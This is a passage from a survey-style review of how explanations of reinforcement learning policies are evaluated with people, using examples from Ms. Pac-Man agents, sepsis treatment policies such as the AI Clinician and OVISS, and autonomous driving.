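Many studies ask people to rate an explanation, for instance on how clear or satisfying it is. Gyevnar and Towers object that ratings measure people's opinions, not whether the explanation helps them do anything. Ratings may also depend on how the questions are worded and who responds. They want researchers to measure "actionability", which they define as an explanation's ability to affect or change human behaviour. Because a convincing but false explanation also changes behaviour, the test needs a task with a right answer to show whether the change is an improvement.

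Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that ratings can mislead researchers, and so can proxy tasks, which are simplified exercises that stand in for the real job. For example, predicting a robot's next move at a screen is a proxy for walking past the robot with a tray of medicines.

Gyevnar and Towers would keep ratings alongside the tasks. People may refuse to use an explanation they dislike, even if it would help them. Recording confidence as well as accuracy also lets researchers find people who are sure of a wrong answer. These people may be worse off than those who saw no explanation.

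People's ratings of explanations sometimes match their performance, but not always. In a second experiment in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, participants who got a new kind of answer to their questions about a team of agents made better predictions and rated the answers more highly. However, the people who preferred simplified text to a decision tree predicted the car's behaviour better with the tree, and a later section describes doctors whose ratings did not predict their behaviour.

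### Four explanations of four Ms. Pac-Man agents

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared several methods on the same task, which few researchers have done. They trained four deep Q-networks to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with its own reward:

- **Eat dots:** +1 for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** +1 for each pill and each ghost.
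- **Survive:** +0.5 for every step the agent stays alive.
- **Lose a life:** −0.5 for every step the agent stays alive, so that it does best by dying quickly.

The 100 participants, recruited online in North America and the UK, saw a game situation with an explanation and picked the agent's goal from these four. Each person answered four questions for each explanation method, which gave 400 answers per method. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Afterwards they rated each method from 1 to 5:

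| What the explanation consisted of | Correct goal | Ease of identifying the goal | Felt understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent playing on from a similar situation in its training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expected in each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| A sentence stating the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| A SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

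Only the video beat guessing for every goal. The reward charts helped mostly with the agent that tried to die, which participants identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent that expected negative rewards, so participants could recognize it by the minus sign. For the other three goals, participants who saw the charts were right about 30% of the time. The next-action sentence worked best for the agent that tried to survive (46.5%), but participants chose "survive" more than any other answer with that method. For the other goals, they were right only about 23% of the time.

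When people were shown saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a given goal differ from those the network uses. A person who sees bright dots may conclude that the agent's goal is to eat them.

Participants were often confident in wrong answers. They marked 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps as "confident" or "very confident", and got 24% of those right. With the next-action sentence, the "very confident" answers were the least accurate, at 21%. Accuracy rose fairly steadily with confidence only when participants saw the video, from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones.

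Participants felt they understood the next-action sentence almost as well as the video, but their accuracy was 24 percentage points lower with the sentence. Based on ratings alone, the sentence would have ranked second and the reward charts last, even though participants identified more goals with the charts than with the sentence.

The study has weaknesses, several of which Towers and colleagues list. It asked only four questions per method and had no attention checks after the introduction, and some participants found the explanations or the survey confusing. The agents sometimes played badly, judged by their own goals. Three of the four methods, including the two that did best, come from earlier work by Towers. No group saw the situations without an explanation, although the next-action sentence comes close to the baseline that Gyevnar and Towers recommend.

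The ranking of the explanations depended largely on the task. The video and the charts describe the agent's future, while the sentence and the saliency map describe one decision. If Towers and colleagues had asked participants for the agent's next action, those given the sentence would have scored close to 100%, because it states the answer.

### Who picks the situations

If researchers test people on encounters where the robot behaves as anyone would expect, they will find that explanations make no difference, because everyone predicts correctly without them. If they pick only surprising encounters, people without explanations will do badly and the same explanations will look valuable. Neither result shows how often an explanation would help during an ordinary shift.

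Participants can also choose which clips to watch. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a tool for searching clips of a simulated car on a motorway. The user picks from menus how a clip should begin and end, for instance "starts in lane 1 behind a car, ends in lane 4", and the program finds matching clips in its recordings. In a first study, 40 participants, who needed no training in logic, answered most questions about such searches correctly.

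In a second study, 13 graduate students looked for a planted fault. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car just below it on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash. Everyone watched the same two clips of this and guessed the trigger. Eight students then investigated with the search tool and five with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. Amitai and colleagues scored the answers from 0 to 3:

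| | Average score for first guess | Average score for final answer | Exact trigger in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool | 1.0 | 1.88 | 4 of 8 |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

Three of the five students with HIGHLIGHTS clips named the right trigger, then gave it up for a vaguer one. They complained that they could not retrieve the clips they needed to test their ideas. One said that even 100 more videos of the same behaviour wouldn't help, because the point was to refute the hypothesis.

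With so few people, chance could easily explain the difference in final answers. The fault also suited the tool, because the menus included both conditions that triggered it, the lane and the position relative to another car. If the car had instead started crashing above a certain speed, which the menus did not include, the students could not have searched for the trigger directly, and the two groups might have done equally well.

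### What the comparison group gets

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) had 65 participants watch an agent play a strategy game based on StarCraft II. All of them saw the same explanation, a diagram of the moves the agent had considered and the outcomes it predicted. The diagram contained ten errors. In one, the agent predicted two new units from a building that can produce only one per round.

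Thirty-three participants followed a structured review adapted from the US Army's debriefings after exercises. They had to say what the agent had done, why they thought it had done it and what they would change. They also had to finish one row of the diagram before starting the next. The other 32 could go through the diagram however they liked.

| Average per participant | Without the review | With the review |
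|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| Recall | 0.080 | 0.233 |
| Precision | 0.116 | 0.179 |

All three differences were significant. Precision rose along with recall, so the review did more than make people report more errors. Testing the diagram only without the review would have made it look nearly useless for finding errors, when part of the problem was that people had no method for reading it.

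Even with the review, participants missed more than three-quarters of the errors, and Khanna and colleagues had made the search easier than it would be in practice. They told participants that the agent would lose, chose two moments in the game because they contained errors, and exaggerated errors that were hard to notice. A hospital engineer would first have to work out which of the robot's thousands of decisions to examine.

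A badly chosen comparison group can make a harmful explanation look helpful. Suppose doctors choose the right dose 60% of the time alone, 75% with a policy's recommendation, and 72% with the recommendation plus an explanation (invented numbers). A study that compares only the first and last groups will find that explained advice raises accuracy by 12 points, although adding the explanation lowered it by three. Measuring the explanation's effect requires a comparison group that gets the same recommendation without the explanation.

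### Which agents and which people

Explanations can make people trust good and bad agents alike. Suppose an explanation raises the share of recommendations that doctors accept from 70% to 90%, whether the recommendations are right or wrong. If the policy is right 80% of the time, the share of appropriate responses (accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones) rises from 62% to 74%. If it is right only 40% of the time, the share falls from 46% to 42%. The explanation would therefore appear harmful in a test of the bad policy alone.

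Participants' knowledge matters in a similar way. Khanna and colleagues recruited people with at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and no courses in AI. Someone who did not know that a building makes one unit per round could hardly have recognized the error about the two units, with or without a structured review, so the review might have appeared worthless in a test with such people.

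### How many people

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 24 people worked with an agent that explained itself by text or audio, and 14 worked with one that gave no explanations. The group without explanations tended to do better, by about half a standard deviation, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.136).

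With groups of 14 and 24 people, the experiment was too small to show that the explanations had no effect. The result is compatible with anything from a large harm to a small benefit. An experiment of this size would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation only about three times in ten. Detecting it eight times in ten would require about 64 people in each group.

Small studies that do reach significance can overstate an explanation's effect. With these group sizes, a difference has to exceed about 0.7 standard deviations to be significant, so if the true difference is 0.5, every significant result will be too large. If researchers published only their significant results, explanations would therefore look more effective than they are.

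### Language models in place of participants

Recruiting enough people is slow and expensive. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested whether multimodal language models, which take in text and images, could stand in for human participants. They adapted five published experiments and gave them to 14 models, which they generally told to pretend to be a participant or user. They checked only whether the models ranked the conditions in the same order as people had, not whether the scores matched.

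They argue that a model can get the order right even if its scores are wrong, as two badly calibrated thermometers can still agree on which of two rooms is warmer. If μ is people's average result with an explanation and ε is the model's error for that explanation, the model is sure to rank explanations i and j correctly when

$$|\varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

In one of the original experiments, people learned to predict blood alcohol levels. They scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with neither. A model that predicts these scores will rank the two explanation types correctly if its errors for them differ by less than 2.2 points, but may reverse them if the errors differ by more.

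Kenny and colleagues report rank correlations, where 1 means the same order as people and −1 means the reverse order. With three conditions, swapping two adjacent conditions in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.5.

| Experiment | Average correlation over 14 models |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to see a recommended film | 0.76 |
| Learning a rule from explained examples | 0.71 |
| Estimating people's incomes with AI advice | 0.67 |
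| Improving a program that predicts diabetes | 0.57 |
| Accepting a plan for getting a loan | 0.51 |

The loan figure is slightly different because it measures whether the models, as people had done, became less willing to follow a plan when it required larger changes.

Eight of the 14 models reproduced the exact human order in the learning experiment, but the models' averages over the five experiments ranged from 0.31 to 0.88. On the diabetes task, two Claude models came closer to reversing the human order than to matching it. Kenny and colleagues excluded another task, guessing people's professions from short biographies, from the main results because the models did so well without explanations that adding them could help little. In the income experiment, the control condition included neither the AI's prediction nor the explanation, so comparisons with it can't separate the effects of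 the two.

The models matched the human results more often when the differences between those results were larger. This limits the models' usefulness, because a small study with real people can also detect large differences.

None of the five experiments involved a policy that acts step by step. The diabetes task came closest, since each model made five attempts and could learn from the earlier ones. In a check of 420 responses from the fourth attempt, 16% misstated what had happened before or repeated a failed proposal without acknowledging it. A model standing in for the nurse would have to watch many clips of the robot and learn its habits, and nobody has yet compared models with people on that task. A language model can also read a tree with 500 leaves without getting tired or bored, so it might well approve of explanations that no nurse would finish reading. Kenny and colleagues recommend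 using the models to narrow down a list of candidate explanations, and do not expect them to replace tests with people.

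## Clinicians deciding with treatment policies

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It affects up to 50 million people a year, according to Festor and colleagues, and about a fifth of them die. Blood pressure can fall so low that the organs no longer get enough blood. Doctors usually respond with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm, so doctors keep adjusting both as the patient's condition changes.

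Nobody knows the best dose for a given patient with sepsis. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave intensive care doctors difficult cases with 14 to 16 possible treatments each. Between them, doctors who worked without advice chose an average of nearly eight different treatments per case. Doctors also cannot check afterwards whether they chose the best dose, because a patient who died on one dose might have died on any other. In radiology, by contrast, a biopsy can show whether a doctor was right about a tumour.

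Repeated decisions with a delayed outcome are what reinforcement learning is for, and sepsis has become one of its main test cases in medicine.

### How the AI Clinician learned from records

An agent in a video game learns partly by trying random actions, which no hospital could allow on patients. Developers of treatment policies therefore use offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from records of what doctors did and what happened next.

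The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Its developers took the records of 17,083 sepsis patients from intensive care units in Boston and divided each stay into four-hour blocks. A clustering algorithm then used more than 40 measurements to sort the blocks into 750 groups, called states, in which patients' conditions were similar. For each state, the AI Clinician recommends a dose of fluid and a dose of noradrenaline, the most common vasopressor.

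With only 750 states, a program can count how often patients in one state who received a certain dose moved to each of the other states, then work backwards from the patients' survival to a value for each dose. The AI Clinician is therefore a table, as in the simplest form of Q-learning, rather than a deep network. Other researchers have used neural networks for the same problem. *Leashing heterogeneous sepsis with phenotype-informed decision support modeling* (Yoon and Shah, 2026) discusses a recent model that combines reinforcement learning with a network for data that change over time.

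The table is not much easier for a doctor to read than a network would be. Its states are unnamed and described only by average measurements. Two patients in the same state would get the same recommendation even if they differed in something that matters, such as how much fluid their hearts can cope with.

### Scoring a policy on patients whom doctors treated

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would have done, using records of patients whom doctors treated by their own judgement. A common method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients who happened to receive what the policy recommends. In its simplest form, the estimate is

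$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i\, G_i}{\sum_i \rho_i}, \qquad \rho_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{policy}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

Here G is the return for patient i, and the weight ρ (rho) compares how likely the policy and the doctors were to choose the treatments that the patient received. Suppose each patient had two dose decisions, and the return is 1 for survival and 0 for death (the cases are invented):

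- **Patient A** received the recommended dose both times. Half of all doctors would have given each dose, so the weight is 1/0.5 × 1/0.5 = 4.
- **Patient B** also received the recommended dose both times, but only one doctor in ten would have given the first. The weight is 1/0.1 × 1/0.5 = 20.
- **Patient C** once received a dose that the policy would never give. The weight is 0.

The policy's estimated survival rate is 20/24, or 83%, if B survived and A died, and 17% if A survived and B died. The estimate depends mostly on one unusual patient, and C's outcome doesn't affect it. Developers reduce this problem by using thousands of patients and capping extreme weights, but few records of long treatments match the policy throughout. In Sivaraman and colleagues' data, doctors and the AI agreed on fluids in 68% of four-hour blocks. If agreement were independent between blocks, they would agree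 for ten blocks in a row only about 2% of the time.

More patients would make the estimate more precise, but it could still be biased because doctors act on information the database doesn't contain. Suppose two patients have identical records, but a doctor sees that one looks much worse and gives that patient more noradrenaline. If such patients die more often, high doses will look harmful in the records. A policy trained on those records may learn to avoid high doses, and an evaluation on the same kind of records will make that choice look correct.

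Preparing the records can also distort them. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, examined what happens when the records of intensive care patients on insulin are divided into equal blocks of time. Suppose a patient's blood sugar rises at 10:20 and a nurse increases the insulin at 10:34. If both events fall in the same block, the usual method pairs the increase with the previous block's blood sugar, so the rise appears to follow the insulin. This reversal affected more than 70% of the pairs in which a high or low reading led to a change in insulin.

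They then trained neural networks on data from 30 virtual diabetes patients and tested them in the same simulator, so they could compare predicted and actual performance. Agents trained on four-hour blocks, the length the AI Clinician uses, did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions they had learned from. Yet off-policy evaluation on data divided into blocks predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the agents achieved. With the original timing, the predictions were fairly accurate. The simulator spaced decisions at random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse, so the error could be much larger or smaller in a hospital.

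### The evidence ladder

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, sets out six rungs between a learned policy and a trustworthy treatment. The right-hand column applies them to sepsis:

| Rung | Question | What it could involve for a sepsis policy |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem match clinical reality? | Checking that patients received the doses on record |
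| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Checking that enough similar patients received the recommended dose |
| Estimation | Does the policy appear to do better? | Several methods of off-policy evaluation, with simple medical rules for comparison |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Other hospitals, patient groups and reward weights |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help in real work? | Recording its advice without showing it, then a controlled trial |
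| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring doses, outcomes and how often doctors override it |

Off-policy evaluation belongs to the third rung. Even a perfect estimate would only show what would happen if doctors followed every recommendation, but they accept some, change some and ignore others. Zhao therefore treats the doctor and the policy as a joint policy, which has to be tested as a whole on the fifth rung.

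Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare, published between 2016 and 2026. Forty-five relied entirely on old records, two used a simulator, and three included a prospective trial with people. Those three trials concerned type 2 diabetes, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and incontinence after prostate surgery. None concerned sepsis. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) report in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that no machine learning system for recommending sepsis treatments has entered practice, and they attribute this to concerns about bias and a poor fit with how experts decide. Nagendran and colleagues report that a prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician was under way in 2023.

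### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

The most prominent recent attempt addresses a narrower question, when to start vasopressin in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. Doctors give noradrenaline first and may then add vasopressin as a second vasopressor, but they disagree about the timing. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as the OVISS study and published in the medical journal *JAMA*, trained a policy on data from 3,608 patients in California. Every hour, the policy chose whether to start vasopressin.

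The researchers evaluated the policy on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. It would have given vasopressin to 87% of them, whereas 31% received it, and would have started it while patients were on a lower dose of noradrenaline (a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, against 0.37). Weighted importance sampling favoured the policy. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' actions matched its recommendations.

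Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded difference between patients could explain away the result only if it raised both the chance of matching the policy and the chance of dying by about 46%. They also looked for effects that should not exist, such as a link between matching the policy and dying in an odd-numbered hour, and found none. But the result was no longer significant when they used two-hour blocks or gave every part of the reward the same weight. By Zhao's standard, OVISS did well on some fourth-rung tests and failed others.

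The reward weights deserve this scrutiny because the policy is trained to maximize the reward they define. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* (2025), an appraisal by Hrishee Vaidya, who also worked on the simulated diabetes trial, notes that each hour of survival added one point and death subtracted 20. Ignoring the rest of the reward, a patient who moved to an ordinary ward after 24 hours scored the same as one who died after 44. Vaidya also criticizes the training method, fitted Q-iteration, because it can favour actions that no doctor took in a given situation. Weighted importance sampling doesn't expose this well because it gives little weight to cases where the policy and the doctors differ. They differed often here, as the policy recommended the treatment in 87% of cases and the doctors gave it in 31%.

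In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, a critical care doctor stressed that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning decides when to start vasopressin better than clinicians do. According to HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock*, the researchers plan to use the model in real clinical settings.

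BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists a randomized trial with 2,050 patients that compares starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches a lower or a higher threshold. A good result for the lower threshold would support the policy's general advice to start early, but it would not show that a policy that uses a dozen measurements every hour does better than a fixed threshold a doctor can remember.

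### 86 doctors and the AI Clinician's doses

No sepsis treatment policy is in routine use, so evidence about how doctors respond to this kind of advice comes from experiments with simulated decisions. Of the three experiments described here, only the one by Nagendran and colleagues used advice from a reinforcement learning policy, the AI Clinician.

The 86 intensive care doctors each saw 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. The researchers had selected 24 real patients, including some for whom the AI Clinician's doses were close to what doctors had given and some for whom they were far apart. Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each. They saw only the patient's data, or the data plus one of three additions:

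| Addition | Average difference from fluid dose without additions | Average difference from vasopressor dose without additions |
|---|---|---|
| Doses that other doctors had given to similar patients | 70 ml an hour | 0.04 µg/kg/min |
| The AI Clinician's recommended doses | 90 ml an hour | 0.05 µg/kg/min |
| The recommended doses with an explanation | 85 ml an hour | 0.05 µg/kg/min |

The differences were significant for both kinds of AI advice but not for the other doctors' doses. The researchers counted a difference in either direction as positive, so some of each figure is ordinary disagreement between doctors. The comparison between the last two rows matters more, and it shows that adding an explanation changed almost nothing. Doctors took a little over 80 seconds in every condition.

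The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average of the assigned state. From this list, a doctor can see why the AI Clinician assigned the patient to that state, but not why patients in that state should get 300 ml of fluid rather than 100. The list would have been the same if the AI Clinician had recommended the opposite. Some doctors commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense as reasons. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this explanation, but only weak evidence against explaining doses in general.

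Doctors who found the explanations more useful did not follow explained advice more closely. A positive attitude to AI and long clinical experience also had no clear association with following it. On average, doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5.

The experiment can't show whether the advice improved the doses, because nobody knows what the right doses were. With the advice, doctors' doses also varied more when a recommendation was higher than what they would otherwise have given, and less when it was lower. A hospital that introduced such a system to make treatment more uniform might end up with less uniform treatment for some patients.

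### A simulated ward with dangerous advice

Festor and colleagues wrote the advice themselves so that they could control whether it was dangerous. Each of the 38 doctors treated six patients in a simulated intensive care ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. The doctors learned beforehand that the AI had done well on old records but that nobody had tested it prospectively. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two extreme over- or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

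Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They would either stop or ask for a senior colleague's opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones. Requests for a senior opinion rose from 40% of cases before doctors saw the advice to 57% after they saw unsafe advice. Junior doctors made these requests far more often than senior ones, so a junior doctor alone at night might be much less safe than these figures suggest.

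The AI's screen also showed four kinds of explanation:

- a sentence on how much better the recommended action's Q-value was than the alternatives
- the predicted effect on short-term mortality
- the five most important measurements
- the three most influential examples from training

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the doctors looked, and worked for 19 of them. These doctors looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look significantly more at the explanations. They also did not go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient to find out what was wrong.

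This result counts against the idea that explanations protect people from bad advice, but an experienced doctor doesn't need an explanation to recognize a tenfold overdose. Explanations would be more useful for a dose that is plausible but wrong for the patient, which the experiment did not include. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so the results can't show whether the explanations helped anyone. A doctor who looked at one briefly may have learned enough from it.

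The researchers also tested pressure from a colleague. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted a recommendation they had intended to stop. A hospital that relies on a doctor to catch errors has to consider how colleagues at the bedside might influence that doctor.

### Doctors who negotiate with advice

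In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues observed and interviewed 24 intensive care clinicians who worked through real sepsis cases with AI recommendations. Some ignored the advice and some trusted it. Many followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or postponed another, which the researchers called negotiation. For example, a doctor might give the recommended fluid but wait an hour before starting the vasopressor. Explanations generally made the clinicians more confident in the AI, but did not necessarily lead them to accept a particular recommendation.

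A 2026 experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues tested with 228 critical care doctors in the United States whether negotiation improves treatment. To produce the advice, a neural network found the 100 most similar patients in the records, and a program then recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. The advice did not come from a reinforcement learning policy, and the model looked only one decision ahead and learned no Q-values.

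On old records, this model had outscored the doctors who treated the patients. But its advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as those in which very different treatments all seemed reasonable. The researchers chose six complex cases for the experiment. A panel of five specialists rated every possible treatment for each case without seeing the AI's advice, and the top-rated treatments counted as optimal. Each doctor decided four to six cases, one of them without advice:

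| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw one recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself. They also did significantly better than doctors who saw options to avoid (p = 0.002). They did not do significantly better than doctors without advice (p = 0.077), so the experiment doesn't establish that the AI improved decisions. The researchers had originally planned to analyse the full range of the panel's ratings, and in that analysis the advantage over doctors who saw options to avoid was only just significant (p = 0.049).

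Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the treatments on a grid, with the amount of fluid along one side and the number of vasopressors along the other. When the recommendation was poor, doctors tended to choose a treatment one step away from it, and such treatments were optimal far more often than those further away. This may explain why mostly poor advice left doctors no worse off. When the recommendation was good, doctors who saw it chose neighbouring treatments less often than doctors without advice. A few wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient, and one said it felt as if someone were watching.

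In the same data, doctors chose the exact treatment that the AI recommended in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% when they saw no advice. The increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones, so some doctors followed bad advice exactly, although others improved on it.

The researchers added the analysis of neighbouring treatments after collecting the data. There were only six cases, and the recommendation was apparently optimal in about two of them, so the pattern may depend on where the best treatments happened to lie on the grid. The analysis still supports the earlier point that counting only acceptance and rejection misses adapted advice, where doctors seem to have contributed the most in this experiment.

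### Evidence, a clear recommendation or reasons

Among the things that might help doctors use a policy well, a clear recommendation has the most direct experimental support. In the 2026 experiment, many doctors were frustrated at being told only what to avoid, and 23 wrote that they would rather know what to do. Doctors who saw several options sometimes received conflicting ones, and one complained that "it is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Less prescriptive advice seems to have drawn doctors' attention away from the patient, although the researchers had expected it to protect their own reasoning. But a clear recommendation is the easiest to copy without thinking, so its benefit depends on doctors having the time and knowledge to question it.

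Doctors say they want evidence that a system works. The 86 doctors in the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues rated randomized trials somewhat more important than observational studies for deciding whether to use an AI system, with averages of 3.33 and 3.01 out of 5. But the same experiment gives a reason not to rely on what doctors say about themselves. None of the three experiments compared doctors who were told that a policy had succeeded in a trial with doctors who were told that it had not, so they don't show how much good evidence would change what doctors do. If London is right that medicine can accept treatments it can't explain, good evidence should change their decisions a good deal.

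The case for giving doctors reasons for a policy's recommendations is harder to judge because the experiments tested it narrowly. Only one experiment compared doctors with and without an explanation, and that explanation described how similar the patient was to a group of patients. No doctors saw a policy's estimates of the benefits and harms of giving more fluid instead of more vasopressor, which they have to weigh themselves.

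Some useful reasons may concern the policy as a whole rather than single decisions. In *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, a review of 46 studies, Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) doubt that clinicians can use a policy without knowing its inputs, its reward and how its results compare with ordinary treatment. A doctor could learn these once, before using the policy. A doctor who knew that a policy had no access to heart scans, for instance, would know to be careful with its fluid advice for anyone with heart failure. For individual patients, the 25 doctors in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* valued information that added to their own knowledge in complex cases, where practice varies and they have discretion.

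In all three experiments, doctors also made only one decision about each patient and never saw the result. The experiments therefore left out the sequence of decisions that most distinguishes a policy from other medical AI. If a doctor gives half the recommended fluid and the policy recommends more a few hours later, the doctor has to decide whether the first dose was too small or the policy is wrong about this patient. None of the experiments tested whether an explanation helps with that decision.

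## People supervising vehicles and sharing space with robots

In the AI Clinician experiment, doctors took just over 80 seconds per patient. A driver who has to take over from an automated car may have less than five seconds, and someone who meets a robot in a corridor may have less than two. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) distinguishes the driver who may have to take control from the passenger in a driverless car, who can state preferences and ask questions but never has to drive. Two other groups are people outside the car, who often have no relationship with it, and engineers who investigate failures.

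| Role | What the person must understand | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Driver who may have to take over | Whether to take control, and which hazard to deal with first | Seconds |
| Passenger | Whether the car is behaving normally, and whether to change or end the trip | Usually minutes |
| Bystander | Where the car or robot will go next | Seconds |
| Engineer | What caused a failure, and where it could happen again | Days or longer |

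Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, cite research in which drivers took 2.5 to 3 seconds on average to take over, and coped adequately when they had five. A bystander can have even less time. If a nurse and the corridor robot are three metres apart and each moves toward the other at one metre per second, they meet in 1.5 seconds. The nurse also has no screen to read an explanation on.

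Engineers and regulators have more time, but their decisions affect every car in a fleet. In November 2026 the driverless taxi company Waymo temporarily restricted its driving on freeways after a ban in California, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). People deciding when to lift such a restriction need to know how the cars behave across many trips, and knowing the reason for a single lane change would help them little.

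### Where cars and robots use reinforcement learning

Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The company trains and tests its driving software in closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic reacts to what the car does. In a replay of recorded traffic, the other cars would repeat their recorded movements even if the simulated car swerved in front of them. Waymo says that closed-loop simulation makes reinforcement learning possible.

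Reinforcement learning is only one part of Waymo's driving system. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the Critic, a component that supplies feedback for reinforcement learning during training. On the road, one network combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser distance sensing), and another interprets complicated scenes. The system also checks correctness and safety while the car is driving. If one of these checks made the car brake, an explanation of the learned policy alone would give a passenger the wrong reason.

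Research vehicles divide the work in a similar way. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a policy that was trained by reinforcement learning without human demonstrations and controlled a car on a crowded city road. Separate modules detected other road users, mapped the lanes and supplied the points to drive towards. Developers can also add reinforcement learning late in training. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) surveys methods for improving how an existing driving policy behaves in traffic that responds to it.

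A policy can also learn in a real car while a person supervises it. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), the car behaved almost randomly at first, and the human driver often had to take over. Takeovers became rarer between 10,000 and 40,000 training steps, then rose again at around 50,000, when the researchers introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 80,000 steps, the car completed the route alone. A supervisor who relaxed at step 40,000 would have been relying on experience from much easier traffic.

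### CEMA: rerunning the traffic to find a cause

Suppose an automated car changes lanes after another car cuts in front of it and slows down, and a passenger asks why. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, answer such questions with a method called CEMA:

1. Return a simulation of the traffic to a moment before the lane change.
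2. Run it forward 100 times. The other drivers behave somewhat differently each time, so the car changes lanes in some runs and not in others.
3. Compare the two groups of runs.

The comparison produces two kinds of reason. A teleological reason gives the purpose of an action. To find it, the program calculates for each part of the car's reward, such as travel time or collisions,

$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}[r_c \mid \text{lane change}] - \mathbb{E}[r_c \mid \text{no lane change}]$$

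Here r_c is part c of the reward, and 𝔼 is its average over a group of runs. Suppose the car takes an average of 42 seconds to reach its destination in the runs with a lane change and 50 seconds in the others, with no collisions in either group. The program's answer would be that changing lanes decreases the time to the goal.

A mechanistic reason describes the events that led to the action. To find one, the program goes back further, to before the car's previous action, and describes each vehicle's behaviour with yes-or-no features such as "slower than us". It then fits a simple statistical model that predicts from these features whether the car changes lanes, and reports the features with the largest weights. In this example, the reason is that the other car is slower and braking. The program analyses the periods before and after the lane change began separately, because the same behaviour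 can have opposite effects at different moments.

The answers agreed with explanations experts wrote for the same four traffic scenes. The method still found the main causes in a scene with 20 vehicles and 180 features, most of them irrelevant.

However, the program's answers depend on the simulation. In one scene, the car enters a junction without stopping, and the passenger asks whether this could have caused a collision. The program replies that it would not have, because the other car was turning left and had stopped. This reply is a prediction about a human driver, so it will sound more certain than it should if the simulated drivers never pull out when they shouldn't.

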